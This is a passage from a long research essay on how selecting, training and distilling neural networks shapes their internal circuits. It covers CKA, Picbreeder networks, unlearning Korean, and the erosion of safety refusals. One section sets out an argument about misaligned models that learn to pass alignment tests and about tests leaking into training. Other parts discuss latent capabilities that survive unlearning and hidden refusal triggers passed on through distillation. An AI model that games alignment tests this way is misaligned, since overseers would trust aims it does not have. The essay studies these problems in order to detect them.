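where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional. Renumbering the neurons makes no difference, which matters because neuron 12 in one model has no special relation to neuron 12 in another.

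Two models with a high CKA may still use different circuits. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) compared networks that read handwritten digits and were statistically indistinguishable by CKA, and found that they differed in circuit structure and in how sharply their neurons responded to particular inputs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that CKA can also underestimate similarity, when two models encode the same thing in ways related by a transformation that CKA doesn't allow for.

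How different two models look inside can depend heavily on the measure. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model and its fine-tuned version had a CKA similarity above 0.98 in most layers and about 0.94 in the last. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning also stayed above 0.96. But when the researchers used a second network to break those activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time, the similarity fell as low as 0.557. Some of that drop may come from the second network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that, with a related method, apparent differences between models can arise partly from how researchers trained the tool that extracts the features.

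Ablation, which means disabling a component or replacing its activations with those from another input, gives causal evidence. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested circuits by corrupting everything outside them and checking whether the model still did the task. They accepted the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, so up to a fifth of the performance could depend on parts they left out. Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant if another part of the model compensates for it.

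The effect of a component may also depend on what feeds into it. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) describes experiments that move the later layers of a fine-tuned model into the base model it came from. In one mathematics model, the transplanted layers had a large effect even though the earlier layers had not been fine-tuned on mathematics. In other models, the later layers worked mainly when paired with the earlier layers from the same fine-tuned model. Even models trained on identical target responses could differ in how they divided the work between earlier and later layers.

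### Retraining the same network

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested whether shared training removes the internal differences left by earlier training in a different order. Each pair of digit-reading networks started with identical weights. One network learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits in the same sequence. Within 10,000 of these shared steps, 16 of the 20 pairs came within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy, with both networks at 97% or above. At that point, their average CKA, a measure of similarity between internal representations with a maximum of 1, was about 0.86 over two layers. In a separate experiment with five pairs, it was about 0.81 after 50,000 shared steps, so five times as much shared training had not made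 the networks' representations converge.

Probes with 500 labelled examples per digit read the digits almost equally well from both networks, which suggests that the networks held the same information in different arrangements. After 10,000 steps, the paired networks also gave different answers on 2.74% of images, and their error rates added up to about 2.9%. If both figures cover the same images, the networks made most of their errors on different ones, and comparing their individual answers would have shown that the networks weren't interchangeable.

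Bali and colleagues also found variation in small language models. They trained 26 designs from scratch, most of them 50 times each with different seeds, and compared their attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on at each position. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more for the model's predictions, although the correlations were small and noisy.

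The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more alike across copies than the heads that fed into it. That would explain how different heads can lead to similar predictions. But Bali and colleagues used CKA to compare the streams and a different measure to compare the heads, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

The amount of variation also depended on the training recipe. When Bali and colleagues switched to an optimiser that keeps weights from growing too large, the heads of deeper models became considerably more alike across copies, while prediction quality hardly changed. A developer could therefore greatly reduce the variation available to selection without seeing it in the test scores.

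### Circuits and phases that recur

Other evidence suggests that training often produces the same method. Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that John's name has occurred twice, others use this to shift focus away from John, and a third group copies Mary's name or suppresses John's.

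The heads that did this work changed during training, but the three-step method stayed the same. In a model of 160 million parameters, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, and others took its place. Tigges and colleagues found the method in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, although the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the larger ones used. Selecting among these checkpoints could change which head copies the name but not the method, because every checkpoint used the same one.

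These were easy tasks, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder ones may allow more varied algorithms. Even an easy task can be solved in more than one way, as modular addition shows. But Tigges and colleagues' result is direct evidence about checkpoints from one run, which are the candidates developers usually have. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) extends the evidence for convergence to separate runs. It maps how sensitive the attention heads of four small models are to different tokens, and finds that models from different seeds share the same large-scale structure. The models still differed in smaller ways, so broad similarity is compatible with the variation in individual heads that Bali and colleagues found.

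Learning phases recur even more widely. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints and found that the models' predictions first followed the frequency of single words, then of two-word sequences, and then of longer ones. After the first 80 training steps, the probabilities from comparable models of three architectures correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. This is strong evidence that outputs converge, but the mechanisms behind them must differ at least partly, because two of the architectures, Mamba and RWKV, don't use the attention heads of a transformer.

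Outputs don't always converge either. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the full next-token probabilities of Pythia models trained from five seeds. The models' predictions became more alike until about step 256, then diverged until about step 2,000 as the models learned to use context, even though each model kept improving at prediction. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models' hardly did. On rare tokens, predictions were less alike at the end of training than at the start. A benchmark average would not show most of this variation.

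### How closely scores track internals

Selecting models by score shifts an internal trait consistently only if the trait varies with the score. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, measured both in merged models. They used five merging methods to combine a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model with related models specialised in mathematics or code. They then tested the models on standard benchmarks and used more than 160 probing tasks to measure how much linguistic information the models' last layers contained.

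Benchmark scores correlated only weakly with how much linguistic information a model contained. The strongest correlations, for word structure and sentence structure, ranged from 0.14 to 0.33. Merged models mostly scored between their two parents on the benchmarks, but they often contained more information about word and sentence structure than either parent. Choosing the model with the highest benchmark score would therefore have been a poor way to find the one with the most linguistic information.

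These correlations are the closest this literature has to the figure a breeder would want, but they are very uncertain. They come from only ten merged models, made with five methods and two pairings, all from the Qwen2.5 family. If each model counts as one observation, chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.33. Probes also measure information that a model may not use, and a correlation with the strength of a working circuit could be higher or lower.

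*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) examines how models change internally during alignment training, which is meant to make them helpful and harmless. At each checkpoint, the researchers gave a model 750 prompts and treated its activations on each prompt as a point in space. Persistent homology describes the shape of this cloud of points by joining all points within some distance of each other, gradually increasing that distance, and recording when clusters merge and when loops appear and close.

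In four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, the shape of the cloud changed most during early training. Three of the models had no earlier instruction training and refused only about 2–3% of harmful requests throughout the experiment, so testing only refusals would have missed this internal change. The models' next-token probabilities, a finer measure of their outputs, did change. The shape changed fastest at about the same time or slightly earlier. Its change is weak evidence of new mechanisms, because the shape of the cloud can't show which circuits changed.

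### Branches that diverge under the same training

Further training can reveal hidden differences between models that behave alike. If two such models receive identical training and then consistently behave differently, their weights must have differed beforehand.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran this test in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, using a model with about 1 billion parameters. They made six copies of one checkpoint that had been trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text, such as ordinary web text, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers. They then fine-tuned all six in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, the six models scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability.

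The next stage trained every branch for helpfulness on the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which made the models refuse harmful requests less often. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text branch and 24.0 in the safety-text branch. When Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task instead, both branches reached about 59% accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and only 6.1 in the safety-text branch. Earlier training on safety text and then web text gave much less protection than training on the same two texts in the opposite order.

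This experiment comes close to directly testing whether choosing a checkpoint changes what forms in it later. The safety-text branch never scored higher than the web-text branch before the last stage. A team that kept the higher-scoring branch would have kept the web-text one, which later lost more of its refusals, and the team could not have foreseen this from its tests. Lu and colleagues compared only behaviour, so it is unknown which circuits differed between the branches or whether new ones formed.

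However, the branches matched only on the tests used, and the safety-text branch was already slightly less capable in general before the last stage. The effect also shrank as the final text became a smaller share of the model's training data. The same 500 million tokens gave about 9 points of protection after 49 billion tokens, 3 points after 504 billion and 0.5 after 4 trillion. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so a brief difference in their final data may hardly matter, though a longer final stage could still leave a hidden difference.

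### How large a correlated response could be

The correlated response is proportional to how much the unmeasured trait varies among the candidates and to how strongly the inherited part of that trait correlates with the inherited part of the score. This variation depends mainly on where the candidates come from. Models from different seeds, data orders or architectures can differ considerably, especially in their middle layers. Late checkpoints from one run may do a task with different attention heads but by the same method.

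The merging study's correlations give a rough idea of the other quantity. If a team chooses among ten new candidates each round and half of the winner's advantage lasts, as in the earlier example, correlations of 0.14 and 0.33 would shift the internal trait by about 0.5 and 1.3 standard deviations over five rounds. Chance alone would typically shift it by about 1.1. The first two estimates also assume that the measured correlations carry over to later models, which Sigrist and Waldis did not test.

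When candidates behave almost identically, their internals can still vary, but their scores give the team little basis for choosing among them. With 256 problems and four sampled answers to each, the standard deviation of a checkpoint's accuracy from sampling alone can be as high as about 1.6 points. A one-point gap, like the one between Lu and colleagues' branches, would be hard to distinguish from that noise, so the choice between them would be nearly random. The internals of later models would then change through drift, but the change could still be large enough to matter. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the amount of refusal that survived the next stage differed by about 8 points depending on which of two nearly equal branches was chosen.

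A more detailed test would make the choice less random. A team that measured confidence as well as accuracy could favour clock networks over pizza networks, and a team that briefly trained each candidate further could favour branches that keep their refusals. Both teams would still select by outputs alone, but their choices would now depend partly on internal differences that had been left to chance.

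## Does choosing between finished models differ from training on the same test?

A team with a good test for an internal trait can finish training several models, test them all and keep one that passes. Or it can put the test into training, so that gradient descent pushes a single model towards passing. The AI researcher Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that although both methods produce a model that passes, the two models may differ greatly in how likely they are to have the trait. His example is alignment, which here means that a model has the aims its developers intended and doesn't merely behave well during tests.

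### One test, two uses

Suppose developers have a list of training methods, and 10% of the methods produce an aligned model. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. If they train 100 models with methods picked at random, about ten will be aligned, and nine of those will pass. Nine of the 90 misaligned models will pass too, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The chance is the same if the developers train models one at a time and keep the first that passes, which takes five or six attempts on average.

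In terms of odds, the rule is

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

The odds start at 1 to 9. A pass multiplies them by the ratio of the two pass rates (the likelihood ratio), which is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds after a pass are 1 to 1.

Now suppose the team adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. MacDermott assumes that for any misaligned model that fails, there is another with nearly the same weights that passes but is still misaligned. Gradient descent can then remove the penalty by changing the weights slightly, without changing the model's aims. Nearly every model passes, so passing is almost no evidence of alignment, and the chance of alignment probably stays at 10%. MacDermott says "probably" because nobody can be sure how the penalty would change the path of training, whereas the 50% for resampling follows from the assumptions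 alone.

He compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French, where the test is to translate one sentence. If you stop strangers in the street and ask them to translate it, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if you put the sentence and the prize on a poster, the first person to walk past can look up the answer.

Resampling, like any choice between finished models, depends on how many of the candidates are aligned. If 1% are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, so the team ends up with an aligned model about 2% of the time. MacDermott accepts that his method would be of little use in that case.

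### Testing the next generation

Suppose the team builds the next model from the one that passed, and the new model inherits its parent's alignment or misalignment unchanged. Whether the team learns anything new from a second pass depends on why some misaligned models passed the first time.

Misaligned models may have passed because of something lasting in their weights, such as a tendency to give the expected answer whenever a question looks like a test. Their descendants then inherit both that trait and the misalignment. Every descendant of a passing model passes the same test again, so the chance of alignment stays at 50% however many generations follow. But if the team uses a new, equally good test whose errors are independent of the first test's, a second pass multiplies the odds of alignment by 9 again, to 9 to 1, or 90%. Passing a third independent test would raise the chance to almost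 99%.

Independence is a strict condition, because it requires that only 10% of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second. Two questionnaires with similar questions would probably not meet it, because a model that had learned to answer one well would do well on both. But running the same test again can be as good as using a new one if the first errors came only from chance in which answers were sampled.

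| Second test | Aligned models that pass again | Misaligned models that pass again | Chance of alignment after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test, descendants always inherit the result | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Same test, half of descendants inherit the result and half get a fresh one | 95% | 55% | 63% |
| Test with independent errors | 90% | 10% | 90% |

A team that has deleted its other candidates will have trouble replacing a model that fails the second test. On these assumptions, all descendants of a misaligned parent are misaligned, so choosing among them can't help, and the team would need a candidate from another line. Further training could also damage the alignment a model inherits, and testing the parent would not reveal that.

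### When candidates are not fresh draws

MacDermott's calculation treats every candidate as an independent draw, but critics objected that real candidates are correlated. The same people devise the training methods, using much the same data and with the same blind spots. If alignment is hard, perhaps none of their methods works. Correlation is especially strong among ten checkpoints from the end of one run, which may all be aligned or all misaligned.

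Suppose the ten checkpoints are either all aligned or all misaligned, with a 10% chance that they are aligned, and the test's errors differ from checkpoint to checkpoint. If the checkpoints are aligned, at least one will almost certainly pass. If they are misaligned, at least one will still pass 65% of the time. A team that keeps a passing checkpoint and ignores the others therefore has an aligned model only about 15% of the time.

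The failures are much more informative than the single pass. In this example, about nine of ten checkpoints would pass if they were all aligned, but only about one would if they were all misaligned. A team that counted the passes could tell the two cases apart almost perfectly, and if just one checkpoint passed, it should reject that one too. One critic recommended using failures this way, to identify and drop bad training methods, instead of just drawing again.

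Developers also don't search at random. MacDermott acknowledges that they use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, and that they usually want the highest score, not just a pass. He still considers their search much closer to random search than gradient descent is, and notes that overfitting to a validation set is far less of a problem in practice than one would expect from his critics' comparison with training.

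However, the assumption that makes training fail in MacDermott's example can also make repeated selection fail. Suppose a team slightly changes a misaligned model's weights in many ways, keeps the version with the highest test score and repeats. If a misaligned model that passes has similar weights, this search can find it without computing gradients. The important difference is therefore between independent candidates and small variations on the last winner. When each generation of models starts from the weights of the best previous checkpoint, selection is partly a search through such variations, so the benefit he calculates clearly applies only to the first choice among unrelated candidates.

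Critics also questioned whether any test can be kept out of training. Almost every training objective is correlated with some measures of alignment, and text from the internet may include examples of the test that a team intends to hold back. If ordinary training has already taught half of the misaligned models to pass, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.8, and a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to only 17%.

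Training on a test can also do some good. If it steered models towards better aims before their aims became hard to change, it might raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. Every model would then pass the test, making it useless as a check, but the team would still do better than the 50% it gets from resampling. Nobody has measured these quantities for alignment. MacDermott's argument shows that the same pass can mean different things depending on how a model came to pass, but not that choosing is always the safer use of a test.

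### Guessing the weights

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues tested selection without gradients. They guessed the weights of neural networks at random and checked which networks fitted the training data. According to *Neural Redshift* (2024), those networks also did well on unseen test data. A network can therefore generalise without gradient descent, at least on problems small enough for guessing to work.

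Trying random networks until one fits the data quickly becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. If a random network had an even chance of getting each yes-or-no label right, only about one in a million would fit 20 examples, and one in 10³⁰ would fit 100. Random networks are not quite like coin tosses, but a team could never find a language model by trying them at random.

The result has the same form as MacDermott's argument. Networks that fit the training data can behave well or badly on new data, and the chance of randomly choosing a good one depends on how common good ones are among them. According to *Neural Redshift*, bad networks with low training error exist, but random sampling is unlikely to find them. The paper attributes this to the network's design, which makes most random weights produce simple functions. The experiment still worked with a different loss function,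 but it failed with an architecture that lacked this bias toward simple functions.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a version of the claim for networks whose neurons output zero for negative inputs. Imagine that a small network with width w and depth d could produce the data, and that we draw the weights of a larger network, with width W and depth D, uniformly from all those that fit n examples. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the larger network is wrong is at most of the order of

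wdWD / n,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The reason is that a large network can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways, since many of the extra weights can vary without affecting the output. Networks that compute the right function therefore take up much more of the weight space than networks that fit the examples and fail elsewhere.

So selecting models by their outputs can reliably give good outputs on new data, though the theorem doesn't cover which circuits produce them.

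### Networks bred by people

The experiment closest to this question compared the internals of networks selected by people with those of networks trained by gradient descent. The selected networks came from Picbreeder, a website open from 2008 until around 2016 where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the site mutated them to produce a new set. Users could publish their favourites for others to continue from.

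Each picture came from its own small neural network. The network took a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returned the pixel's colour. Users chose whole networks by their images alone, so this was selection by output over many generations.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues took three Picbreeder networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They first rearranged each network into regular layers without altering its computation. They then gave the same layers new random weights and trained them by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce all the pixels of the original 256 × 256 picture. The resulting pictures looked practically identical to the originals.

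Because the only input is a position, Kumar and colleagues could record a neuron's activation at every position and draw the result as an image. The image shows everything the neuron does, and no such complete record is possible for a language model. In the bred skull network, left–right symmetry appeared in an early layer and continued through later ones, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, most neurons showed irregular patches with no obvious relation to a skull, and the face became symmetrical only at the output, after 12 layers.

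They also changed one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the bred skull network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the bred apple network, one weight swung the stem without affecting the fruit. In the trained copies, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry, and weights that changed the apple's size also altered its stem.

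Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' internals fractured, because separate parts of the network do what one part could do, and entangled, because things that should vary independently change together. They call the bred networks' internals unified and factored.

An orderly network can look disorderly if its features are spread across combinations of neurons. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues redrew the trained skull network's activations along their main directions of variation, which made them only slightly more orderly. When they changed weights along random directions, the bred skull kept its symmetry but the trained one still became distorted. Copies built from a more common type of neuron were also disorderly.

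The contrast is striking, but most of the evidence is visual and comes from three pictures. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to print, though they published the full set online. Their result clearly shows that the internals differ, but it is much weaker evidence that selection caused the difference.

### What made the bred networks orderly?

Picbreeder's users did not choose pictures by the same test that was used to train with gradient descent. Gradient descent was fitting the finished skull from its first step, while the users had no fixed goal. Whoever first noticed a skull-like picture may not have set out to make a skull. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps of breeding, before there was any face, and later networks built on it. Users may also simply have liked symmetrical pictures, and so selected for symmetry early on without thinking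 about networks.

Kumar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Woolley and Stanley tested selection with a fixed goal, which Picbreeder lacked. They used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm but had a computer select networks for their similarity to a given Picbreeder image. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks. Size is only a rough sign of disorder, but the result suggests that selecting towards a fixed target, like training towards one, doesn't produce tidy internals. Choosing checkpoints by benchmark accuracy is more like this experiment than like Picbreeder.

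Each new screen also showed users something a benchmark doesn't measure, the mutated offspring of the networks they had just chosen. If a network's internals were disorderly, most of its offspring would look broken, and users would tend to abandon it. Selection on pictures could thus favour orderly internals as a correlated response, because the offspring's pictures reflected how the parent was built. This fits Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that networks which are easy to adapt come to dominate an open-ended search. A team could imitate this kind of selection by testing copies of each checkpoint with slightly changed weights, as well as the checkpoint itself.

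Growth may also explain the difference, because Picbreeder's networks began small and gained neurons and connections over generations, while the trained copies had their full size from the start. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, gave it new random weights and trained it with gradient descent. Some of the trained neurons became symmetrical, although the network was still less orderly than the original. At least part of the difference therefore seems to come from the wiring, which gradient descent can make some use of even if selection produced it.

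Do and colleagues also started from a densely connected trained network and repeatedly removed neurons that closely duplicated others, retraining the network after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical features. To measure order, they changed each weight slightly and had an AI model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods scored zero on all three pictures. The score also fell quickly when they added or removed layers.

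They also argue that as a network gets wider, orderly solutions make up a smaller share of all low-error weight settings, although they call part of the supporting count coarse. This is compatible with Madhow and Wang, because most weight settings that fit the data could compute the right function while only a tiny fraction compute it in an orderly way. If so, resampling by test score would usually find a network with good outputs and disorderly internals.

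### Why the difference matters for the next generation

Like Lu and colleagues' branches, two networks that draw the same skull may respond differently to further training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, demonstrate this first with the function y = |x|, which they can write as

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

A network built by hand from these two parts has one weight that sets the slope on both sides. Lehman and Stanley trained it only on positive x, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again for 20 cycles. When they changed the slope in small steps, the network stayed nearly accurate for negative x. Networks that had learned |x| by gradient descent lost accuracy on the negative side much faster.

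Lehman and Stanley then did the same with Picbreeder images. In one test, they trained skull networks to open and close the mouth 30 times, using only the part of the image around it. The bred network preserved the rest of the face, while the face in the trained copy gradually degraded, even though they had searched for the network size, depth and optimiser that gave the trained copies the best results. When they painted an arbitrary X on one side of the skull, both kinds of network forgot a lot, so the bred network's orderly internals helped only with changes that suited them.

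Most of the target images came from changing a single weight in the bred network, which might have given it an unfair advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model draw one skull with a smaller nose and another with its mouth opened differently, and the bred network again forgot less. Adding spare neurons to the bred networks made them forget more, even though their pictures were unchanged at the start.

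Breeding may not be the only way to get orderly networks. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the activations of the first, and rewarded the first for making its activations easy to compress. The first network then drew the butterfly with much more regular internals. With the same method, a small transformer learned to generalise in division modulo 97 in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. Gradient descent can therefore produce more orderly internals if the loss includes them, but training on the outputs alone didn't. Stanley and Lehman co-wrote all three of these studies of Picbreeder networks, so an independent replication would be valuable.

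A better test of what selection contributed would keep the mutation and growth rules fixed and change only who chooses. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues built most of what such a test needs for *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026). They recreated Picbreeder with AI models in place of the users, ran 2,000 breeding sessions per experiment and repeated each experiment six times. They also ran a version with every choice made at random. The AI models' archives contained more recognisable objects than the random ones but were less varied than the archive made by people.

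Earle and colleagues compared the images and their family trees, not the circuits that produced them. If someone drew the neurons of these networks as Kumar and colleagues did, the random version would show how much order comes from mutation and growth alone. Any further order in the networks that people or AI models chose would be much better evidence that choosing by output can shape how networks work inside.

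## How much of a teacher's internal workings does its student inherit?

A model that starts from a selected checkpoint's weights inherits all of that checkpoint's circuits, but a student that learns only from the checkpoint's outputs could learn to produce them using different circuits.

### The distillation loss

A language model first computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next, and then converts the logits into probabilities. As Haskins and Adams explain in *Distilled Circuits* (2025), distillation typically softens these probabilities with a temperature T:

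p(v) = exp(f(v)/T) / Σ exp(f(u)/T),

where f(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over all tokens u. Three tokens with logits of 5, 3 and 0 have probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6% when T = 1, and 69%, 25% and 6% when T = 2. At the higher temperature, the teacher's less likely tokens contribute more to the loss.

With q for the teacher's softened probabilities and p for the student's, the loss is the average over many texts of

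D(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log [q(v)/p(v)].

Liang and colleagues' loss swapped p and q. D(q‖p) is large when the student gives little probability to a token that the teacher often predicts, while D(p‖q) is large when the student often predicts a token that the teacher rarely does. According to *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), the standard loss also has a term for the correct answers in the training data.

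Both versions of D reach zero when the two models' probabilities agree, whatever the student's weights are. Suppose a student's output is E(x) + g·K(x), where E is a circuit for English, K is a circuit for Korean and g is a weight that controls how much K contributes. If its teacher can't process Korean, gradient descent can lower the loss by breaking K or simply by reducing g. The slope of the loss for every weight inside K is proportional to g, so K changes more slowly as g approaches zero. Once g is zero, K remains in the network but has no effect on the output, and raising g again would restore the student's Korean.

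*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can represent their inputs in dissimilar ways even when the D between their output probabilities is very small. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and the paper's experiments suggest that larger models may tend towards similar representations anyway.

### Korean that the outputs didn't reveal

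Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. The English-only model served as the teacher for two students. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, and both were trained to match the teacher's outputs on English and Korean text. In both cases the loss fell towards zero, so the students' outputs on Korean nearly matched those of a model that had not been trained on Korean.

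Lee and colleagues then trained the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean the bilingual model had originally seen. They tried ten learning rates and reported the fastest recovery at each point. The student with bilingual starting weights relearned Korean quickly, while the student with random starting weights was about as slow as the teacher.

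The first student's Korean came from its starting weights, since the teacher had none. Imitating the teacher had suppressed the Korean without removing it. Researchers call an ability that a model doesn't show but regains after little training a latent capability. The same thing happened with arithmetic in a 300-million-parameter model, where the teacher could add and subtract but had never learned to multiply or divide.

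As with Lu and colleagues' branches, the two students' outputs gave almost no reason to prefer either, but choosing between them would have determined whether the next model could easily recover Korean. Lee and colleagues measured how fast the students relearned Korean, but not their circuits, so the experiment doesn't show whether the first student kept whole Korean circuits or only parts that made relearning easier.

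### When the teacher has the latent capability

Developers who want to remove an ability rarely have a teacher that never had it. They usually take a model that has the ability and train it to stop showing it, which is called unlearning. Lee and colleagues tried three ways of making their bilingual model unlearn Korean. The most effective was training it to give every token equal probability on Korean text. After 100 steps, its error on Korean had risen from 3.47 to 12.38 nats, equivalent to going from guessing among about 32 equally likely tokens to guessing among about 240,000. Its error on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99 nats.

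This model still relearned Korean quickly. But when Lee and colleagues used it to teach a student that started from scratch, the student relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on English. The student learned its teacher's English and apparent ignorance of Korean, but little of the teacher's hidden ability in Korean.

This works only if the teacher suppresses the ability well. One of the other methods pushes a model's activations in a random direction when the model processes unwanted text. In the arithmetic experiment, this method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for the method of even predictions, and did more damage to addition and subtraction. That teacher's student was less resistant to relearning.

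A student may inherit more from its teacher's outputs than developers notice. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a hidden trigger that made a teacher refuse requests transferred only weakly to students trained on the teacher's text, but considerably more to students trained on its logits.

### Between a copy and a fresh start

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining it. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed teacher's weights and used the result as the student's starting point:

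θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN.

Here θ is the teacher's weights, N is random weights like those of an untrained network, α is the amount of damage and β is the strength of the noise. The student starts as an exact copy of its teacher when α = 0, and is a fresh-start student when α = β = 1. The teacher was then distilled into the damaged student until the student had recovered 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted material or had gone through the pretraining data once.

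Students with more damage took longer to repair and were harder to retrain in the unwanted ability. For Korean, resistance improved noticeably at α = 0.2, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At α = 0.6, repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The value of β mattered much less than that of α, and just shrinking all the weights could also work.

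More damage also means more training during the repair, and that extra training alone might have overwritten the latent ability. The first experiment makes this unlikely, because the student that started from undamaged bilingual weights still relearned Korean quickly after training on its teacher's outputs for a full pass through the data.

The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, but they were limited to 300 million tokens of distillation, or 0.015% of the model's original training data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model's score fell from 55% to 49% at α = 0.25, to 37% at α = 0.35, and to 25% at α = 0.6, which is no better than guessing among four answers. The students with α = 0.25 resisted relearning better than their teachers,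 but other unlearning methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability.

### Which circuits survive in a smaller student?

Lee and colleagues' students were as large as their teachers. Haskins and Adams studied DistilGPT2, which has 6 layers and 82 million parameters, and its teacher GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million. They compared how the two models continue a series of numbers scattered through a text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They measured performance by the logit difference,

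Δ = f(correct number) − f(last number shown) = log [p(correct) / p(last)].

GPT-2's logit difference was 6.11, meaning it gave the correct number about 450 times the probability of the last one. DistilGPT2's was 3.75, or about 43 times.

To find the circuits, Haskins and Adams went through the layers and tested one component at a time, either an attention head or an MLP (a block that processes each token's representation separately). They replaced the component's activations with its average activations on scrambled examples, and counted it as part of the circuit if this lowered the logit difference by at least 20%. Disabling everything outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by only 19% in the teacher and 20% in the student. When they disabled just the circuit, both models gave the wrong number a slightly higher logit than the right one.

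The student's circuit was much smaller, and each head in it mattered more. The table gives the change in logit difference when Haskins and Adams disabled a head.

| What the head does | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects similar items | −28% | no matching head |
| Detects the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves the numbers to the end of the text | −42% | −73% |
| Finds the next number | −35% | −78% |

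Two of the teacher's MLPs, in layers 9 and 10, help compute the next number. A single MLP in the student resembles them, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69, and appears to do the work of both. Another of the teacher's MLPs, in layer 8, makes the teacher worse by pushing it slightly towards repeating the last number. The student has no equivalent.

Some of the student's circuits had recognisable parts but did not work. When the task was to work out who received a drink from John, GPT-2's logit difference was 3.26 and DistilGPT2's was −0.29, although the student had rough counterparts of several of the teacher's heads. The student also failed when the series used words such as "four, five, six" instead of digits. GPT-2's logit difference on that task was 3.81 and the student's was −1.64, which means the student gave the last word in the series about five times the probability of the correct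 one.

*What Survives Distillation?* (2026) examined the same two models and also found that distillation preserves some circuits better than others. A circuit for judging whether one number is greater than another survived in compressed form, with the student's upper layers doing the work of the teacher's late layers.

### Larger models and a different architecture

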